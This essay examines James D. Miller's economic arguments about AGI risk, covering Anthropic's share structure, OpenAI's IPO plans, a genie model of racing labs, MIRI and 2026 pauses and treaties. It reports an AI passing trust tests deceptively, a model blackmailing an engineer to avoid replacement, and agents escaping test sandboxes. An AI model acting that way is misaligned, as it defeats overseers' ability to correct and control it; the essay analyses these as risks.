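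Public investors who bought these shares have almost no say in the company. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a single special share carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything shareholders decide. The seven co-founders hold it through a joint company, and it entitles them to no profits. Another special share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial claim through it, elect a majority of the board. Business partners such as Amazon and Google mainly hold shares without votes. Anthropic says in its prospectus that public shareholders' votes will generally not affect any outcome. Miller had to assume that small investors have no influence, and Anthropic's rules nearly guarantee it.

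Anthropic's founders come close to Hanson's controlling owner. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that they will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust. Each also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. At least one of them has certainly considered outcomes in which money is worthless. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). He is still building it, so an owner who takes catastrophe into account won't necessarily stop.

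Anthropic's prospectus warned buyers of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It had 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Buyers paid more than expected, as Miller would predict. But they would also have done so if they had dismissed the warning as lawyers' caution, and the sale doesn't show which explanation is right.

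The prospectus also describes a danger that Miller's three outcomes leave out, an AI disaster that does enormous harm but leaves money, courts and lawsuits intact. Nolan quotes a warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover one. Miller's investors are indifferent only to harm so great that nobody is left to sue. Shareholders would lose heavily in a smaller disaster, so they have a selfish reason to want safety work that prevents it. Some of that work, such as keeping a model from acting outside its instructions, should also make extinction less likely.

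OpenAI is still private. It is a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders, and a nonprofit formally controls it. When it filed confidentially for a share offering in June, it said that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out an offering in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. He said that the company had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). This is close to Hanson's case for private firms, though OpenAI's safeguard is a nonprofit rather than an owner with a fortune at stake.

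Although OpenAI is still private, investors committed $122 billion to it in March (EconoTimes, *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI sought another $30 billion in September at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but cut this to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion when investors showed less interest than it had hoped. OpenAI now expects to go public in the first half of 2027, the same article reports. By early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion of new money (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). Enough reluctant investors can evidently change a lab's plans, even if no single one could.

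If a commitment to safety frightened investors away, Anthropic should have had trouble raising money, since Ortutay notes that it presented its offering as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. But investors can take such a commitment as a promise of fewer accidents and lawsuits, which would protect their profits. The firm on Path 3 worries them because it could replace those profits with a paradise, which no lab can do yet. Still, how Anthropic addressed its buyers hints at Miller's problem. Mowshowitz finds that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, and that the company plays down how much it would be willing to sacrifice for safety.

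## Why does competition raise the danger, and why did Miller turn to a charity?

The promoter of the mithril mine argued that somebody else would dig anyway, and a founder with rivals can use the same argument to excuse a dangerous research path. That reasoning requires a rival who is sure to take the same path. Miller's main argument about competition doesn't require such a rival. He introduces it with a story about genies.

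### The genie and the slave point

Miller imagines a conjurer who finds a magical book for summoning genies. She has to choose her genie's power level, but she doesn't know the ideal level, which Miller calls the slave point. A genie close to it will probably obey her and bring her tons of gold. A weaker genie is more likely to be useless, and a stronger one is more likely to escape her control and destroy mankind.

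Before she finishes the spell, she reads in the book that other people are summoning genies at the same moment, all with the same slave point. Miller argues that she should now choose more power. If the slave point is low, another conjurer will almost certainly destroy the world whatever she chooses, so she should give more weight to the possibility that it is high.

Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose the slave point is equally likely to be low or high, and a rival destroys the world 90% of the time if it is low and 10% of the time if it is high. The world survives the rival with a low slave point in 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of cases, and with a high one in 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%. Her choice matters only in these cases, and the slave point is low in 5/50 = 10% of them. She should therefore plan as though the chance of a low slave point were 10% instead of 50%, even though she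 has learned nothing new about genies and the danger to the world is as great as before.

Now replace the genie with an AGI, and let the developer choose between only two power levels:

| | Low slave point | High slave point |
|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | Profitable and under control | Useless |
| Strong AGI | Destroys mankind | Profitable and under control |

A profitable AGI counts as a gain of 1, a useless one as 0 and the destruction of mankind as a loss of D. A developer with no rival can expect 0.5 from a weak AGI and 0.5 − 0.5D from a strong one, so she chooses the weak one. With the rival, in the cases where her choice matters, she can expect 0.1 from a weak AGI and 0.9 − 0.1D from a strong one. She then chooses the strong one unless she thinks extinction is more than eight times as bad as a profitable AGI is good.

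Miller adds that the other conjurers will reason the same way and choose more power too. If the slave point is low, somebody is then even more likely to destroy the world, so each conjurer has a reason to raise the power level again. In the two-level example, if both developers build strong AGIs, neither gains by switching to a weak one, because a low slave point would kill her anyway. Both would prefer to build weak AGIs, and neither would gain by switching to a strong one if she could be sure that the other was being careful too. An agreement that both sides can check might therefore work, at least while one firm's success does not reduce the other's profits.

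### When rivals matter less, and when they matter more

Rivals make no difference if one firm's riches do not reduce another's and fooms are perfectly correlated, so that either every AGI goes foom or none does. A rival's foom matters to a firm only when the firm's own AGI does not go foom, and under perfect correlation a rival's AGI never goes foom unless the firm's does too. Miller's argument applies when the correlation is positive but imperfect, for example because every firm faces the same slave point but has its own luck.

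Competition between firms in a market has an ambiguous effect on the power level. If the slave point is low, either somebody destroys the world or many firms succeed and compete away the profits, so each firm has more reason to plan for a high slave point and choose more power. But the expected prize is also smaller, which gives firms less reason to risk destroying the world. In a military race, by contrast, a country would suffer greatly if only its enemy had a controllable AGI, and Miller concludes that this unambiguously raises the power level.

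He had worried about this case since 2008. His post "Billion Dollar Bots", which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), ends with militaries taking huge risks with AI friendliness to improve their odds of winning. Miller hoped America's lead would be so large that China would not try to compete and the US military could go slowly, but he doubted it because China was growing so fast. Hanson replied that there need not be a race to win. Miller asked him to consider what John von Neumann, who had advocated a first strike on the Soviet Union, would have done. The lead Miller hoped for did not last, and in November 2026 Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that American officials were trying to find out why Chinese models had narrowed the gap.

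The argument also depends on nobody knowing the slave point. Miller suggests it could be low if researchers have by chance missed a large class of simple self-improving programs, or if a desktop computer already has better hardware than the brain. It could be high if brains use a kind of quantum computing. He warns against treating the lack of an AGI so far as evidence that it is high. If AGIs had destroyed humanity in 99.9% of the parallel worlds that branched off from ours since 1 January 2000, everybody still able to consider the question would live in the other 0.1%.

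Unlike the conjurers, who choose once, AI companies build increasingly powerful models and test each one, so they might find the slave point before they pass it. In a later personal essay, *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me*, Miller gives a reason not to count on this, which he calls the King Lear problem. Lear gives his kingdom to the daughters who flatter him, and they turn on him once he no longer has power over them. Similarly, an AI that understands how people judge trustworthiness could pass their tests without being trustworthy.

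### Laws and treaties

Miller doubted that governments could make up for markets' failure to control fooms, as they sometimes do with pollution. Limits on AI research would hurt an economically and militarily advanced country so much that most such countries would be wary of imposing them. Nobody can impose limits on the whole world, and the failure to reach a binding agreement on greenhouse gases shows how hard it is for governments to cooperate against a global harm. He also thought that any ban would almost certainly fail against a few programmers working in secret.

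The point about secret programmers has held up least well, because the strongest models of 2026 need huge numbers of specialised chips, which are much easier to detect than a few people with laptops. Since November, an American rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported that Moonshot, a Chinese lab, expected to take twice as long between major releases if it lost access to this computing power entirely. But if the slave point is low because a desktop computer is enough, chip controls will fail when they are most needed.

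In *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* (Miller, 2024), he uses the example of a bakery to explain his pessimism about governments. If the bakery makes too much noise, the neighbours can bargain with the baker. If it pollutes a whole city, there are too many victims to bargain, but the city government can deal with it. If it pollutes the whole world, countries have to cooperate, and if the harm comes much later, politicians have little reason to act before the next election. Disagreement about whether the pollution is harmful at all makes the problem harder still. The danger from AI has all these features, and he adds that no technology in history has offered markets such a large incentive.

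### A charity for mankind

Miller suggests that a charity might prevent a bad foom if firms and governments won't. Preventing extinction is a public good, so selfish people will pay too little for it. Suppose that $100 million of research would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. A $1,000 donation would then lower it by one in ten million. If the donor values her life at $10 million, this reduction is worth $1 to her, so she would keep her money if she were selfish. But if everyone else values their lives as highly, her donation is worth about $8 billion to the rest of the world. Even a small charity funded by people who care about others could therefore do an enormous amount of good.

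The charity Miller had in mind was the Singularity Institute, now MIRI. Ideally, it would create a utopian foom itself. If it couldn't, its research on friendly AI could make it cheaper for other developers to follow paths that would probably avoid a bad foom.

The public-good problem may explain why Miller and other believers still buy holidays instead of giving the institute everything they can. But he also notes that most people who believe a utopian Singularity is possible, and that cryonics would improve their chances of living to see it, have not signed up to have their bodies preserved after death, though he has. Cryonics benefits the person who pays for it, so a wish to let others pay can't explain why they haven't signed up. Their failure to donate must therefore have other causes too. They may find the Singularity too remote to act on, or believe in it less firmly than they say.

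Miller was not a neutral judge of the institute. By July 2013 he was one of its research advisors, according to MIRI. His Simon & Schuster author page, *James D. Miller*, mentions that the institute had called his work "important", and its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, praised Miller's book. These ties don't make his argument wrong, but the chapter shows only that somebody ought to pay for such work, and it offers no evidence that the institute did it well.

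Miller later did some of it himself. His CV lists a 2018 grant of $78,289 from the Future of Life Institute, another charity concerned with the dangers of AI, for a guide to utility functions. He also ran a prize of up to $1,000 for short essays that applied economic theory to AI alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that are good for people.

### Would firms use a charity's methods?

A charity seems unlikely to build the first friendly AI now that an AI company can raise tens of billions of dollars in a single share offering. Making safe methods cheaper is more realistic, and it would work well for a firm that simply takes the cheaper of Paths 1 and 2. By making the utopian path slightly cheaper, a charity could change such a firm's choice, and with it the future of mankind, for very little money.

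A firm might avoid the friendly framework because it wants to assure investors that it will never choose paradise over profits. Such a firm would refuse the framework even if it were free, so Miller's own model gives a reason to think that some of the institute's best work would go unused.

Investors may accept a framework that also makes failure less likely, an exception Miller notes in a footnote. Suppose a firm has a 2% chance of building an AGI without the framework and a 5% chance with it. If investors think there is a 40% chance that the managers would then choose paradise, their chance of riches with the framework is 0.05 × 0.6 = 3%, which is still above 2%, so they prefer it. They would reject it only if they put the chance of paradise above 60%.

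Today's alignment training seems to fit this exception. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on people's judgements of their answers. People preferred the answers of one such model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. A model that does what its users ask is a better product, so firms pay for this training without a charity's help. Investors also don't have to worry that it will bring about a paradise, since nobody knows whether it would keep a machine friendly if the machine were far more intelligent than people.

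But that uncertainty also means alignment training is not yet the framework Miller had in mind. Customers notice whether an AI follows instructions today, but they can't tell whether it would still follow them once it could safely refuse. In his personal essay, Miller describes a test in which an Anthropic model learned that a company was about to replace it and often tried to blackmail the engineer responsible. Firms have good reason to fix faults that appear in tests and might embarrass them, so a charity would be most useful for research on faults that would stay hidden until an AI had real power.

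### MIRI gives up on the technical solution

MIRI spent most of its first two decades on this kind of research. But at the end of 2020 it announced that the main programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* put policy first, public communication second and research third. MIRI now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time without one.

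MIRI has since campaigned for a halt. In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. That November, MIRI researchers published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of AI training runs, restrict dangerous research, and track AI chips to detect violations.

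Miller recommended MIRI because he thought treaties would fail. MIRI now expects research to fail, so it campaigns for a treaty. Both may be right. In its draft treaty, MIRI tries to address Miller's worry about secret projects by tracking the chips they would need. The draft does less to address his worry that governments would not want to give up the military benefits.

### Pauses and agreements in 2026

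In a 2024 essay, Miller suggests that AI firms could make an agreement of their own. He would let them form a cartel, because restricting competition and innovation would slow the race to superintelligence. Adam Smith complained about this kind of collusion, writing that people in the same trade seldom meet without conspiring to raise prices. Miller acknowledges that the firms might become too powerful, or even use their position to take over the world. One reader objected that each member would have a strong incentive to cheat.

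In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something similar. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. An unreliable measure is a serious problem for any such agreement because, in the two-level example above, a developer is cautious only if she can tell that her rival is too.

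OpenAI had already paused some of its work twice on its own. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training, Axios reported. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. These pauses show that a leading lab can stop without a treaty when something goes wrong. But both were short, and a firm that stops for two weeks gives up little of its lead, whereas Miller's argument concerns restraint that would let a rival win.

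Governments have also done more than Miller expected. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think a research exemption prevents the Commission from regulating such tests. If they are right, the law may not cover the stage at which an intelligence explosion is most likely.

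The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front*. In its account, China said that AI should always remain under human control. Neither country has accepted a limit on how powerful its AI may become, so Miller's doubts about treaties still apply.

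### Miller's later writing on AI risk

In *When two existential risks are better than one* (2018), Miller considers AI together with the great filter, whatever prevents lifeless matter from developing into a civilisation that spreads through space. If the filter lies ahead of us, it might destroy humanity. But an unfriendly AI is a poor candidate for the filter, since it would probably spread through space after killing its makers, and we see no sign of such machines. Miller therefore assumes that humanity faces at most one of the two dangers. He concludes that convincing evidence for both should possibly make us more optimistic than evidence for only one.

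A simple example (not Miller's) shows how this could be true, absurd as it sounds. Suppose the filter, AI and neither are equally likely to be our fate. There is a 50% chance that our methods of detecting danger are perfect, and a 50% chance that they are worthless and raise each alarm at random half the time. If only the filter alarm sounds, the chance that we are safe is one in seven. If both alarms sound, at least one must be false, so the methods must be worthless and the chance that we are safe returns to one in three. This result depends on the alarms sharing a common fault. If they were independent, a second alarm would lower the chance that we are safe.

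By 2023 Miller was less hopeful, and in *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* he put humanity's chance of survival at 10% to 40%. He thought a worldwide halt was unlikely, partly because ageing political leaders might want superintelligence to extend their lives. He thought our best chance was that even an AI with the wrong goals might find it useful to keep us alive and let us have a small part of the universe's resources.

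Miller had already tried to persuade a future superintelligence that serving people is in its own interest, as it is for Adam Smith's butcher and baker. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström and colleagues, 2023) is an open letter to a machine that is indifferent to people. It argues that humans may turn out to be useful later, and that other AIs may refuse to trade with a machine that stole its makers' property. It also argues that the machine might be in a simulation that tests how it treats people, or that powerful aliens might be watching.

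Readers pointed out that a superintelligence would already know these arguments. One, writing as an AI that wanted only to make squiggles, replied that it would keep humans only until it was sure they couldn't help it make squiggles. Another feared that such arguments might persuade a machine to preserve people without making their lives worth living. A third suggested pleading with the people building the AI instead.

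Miller, who had a stroke at 57, writes in his personal essay that he is inclined to refuse a risky radiation treatment because of what AI might do. If AI kills everyone, the treatment will have been pointless, and if it doesn't, it may soon make much safer treatments possible. He calls himself an "AI doomer", though he uses AI every day to manage his pain. He also warns that leaders who believe AI is safe and controllable could be especially dangerous, because they might then think absolute dominance is worth a war over Taiwan.

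Miller wrote *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (Miller, 2026) with extensive help from AI. It matches thirteen dangers of superintelligence with examples from history and nature. For example, athletes take drugs because their rivals do, and fishing fleets destroy the stocks they depend on because any fish they leave will go to someone else. In 2012 he argued that a developer might accept more risk because a rival could destroy the world anyway. He now also stresses that leaders may prefer a chance of disaster to certain defeat, as Japan's did when they attacked Pearl Harbor despite expecting to lose a long war.

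*Precedents for the Unprecedented* collects disasters, so it cannot show how often people avoid them, and Miller agreed in a comment that it would have been stronger with some successful defences. He could have used leaded petrol, already one of his examples. It was profitable and harmed children worldwide, yet country after country banned it for cars, ending with Algeria in 2021. But that took decades, during which scientists could measure the harm and governments could correct their mistakes.
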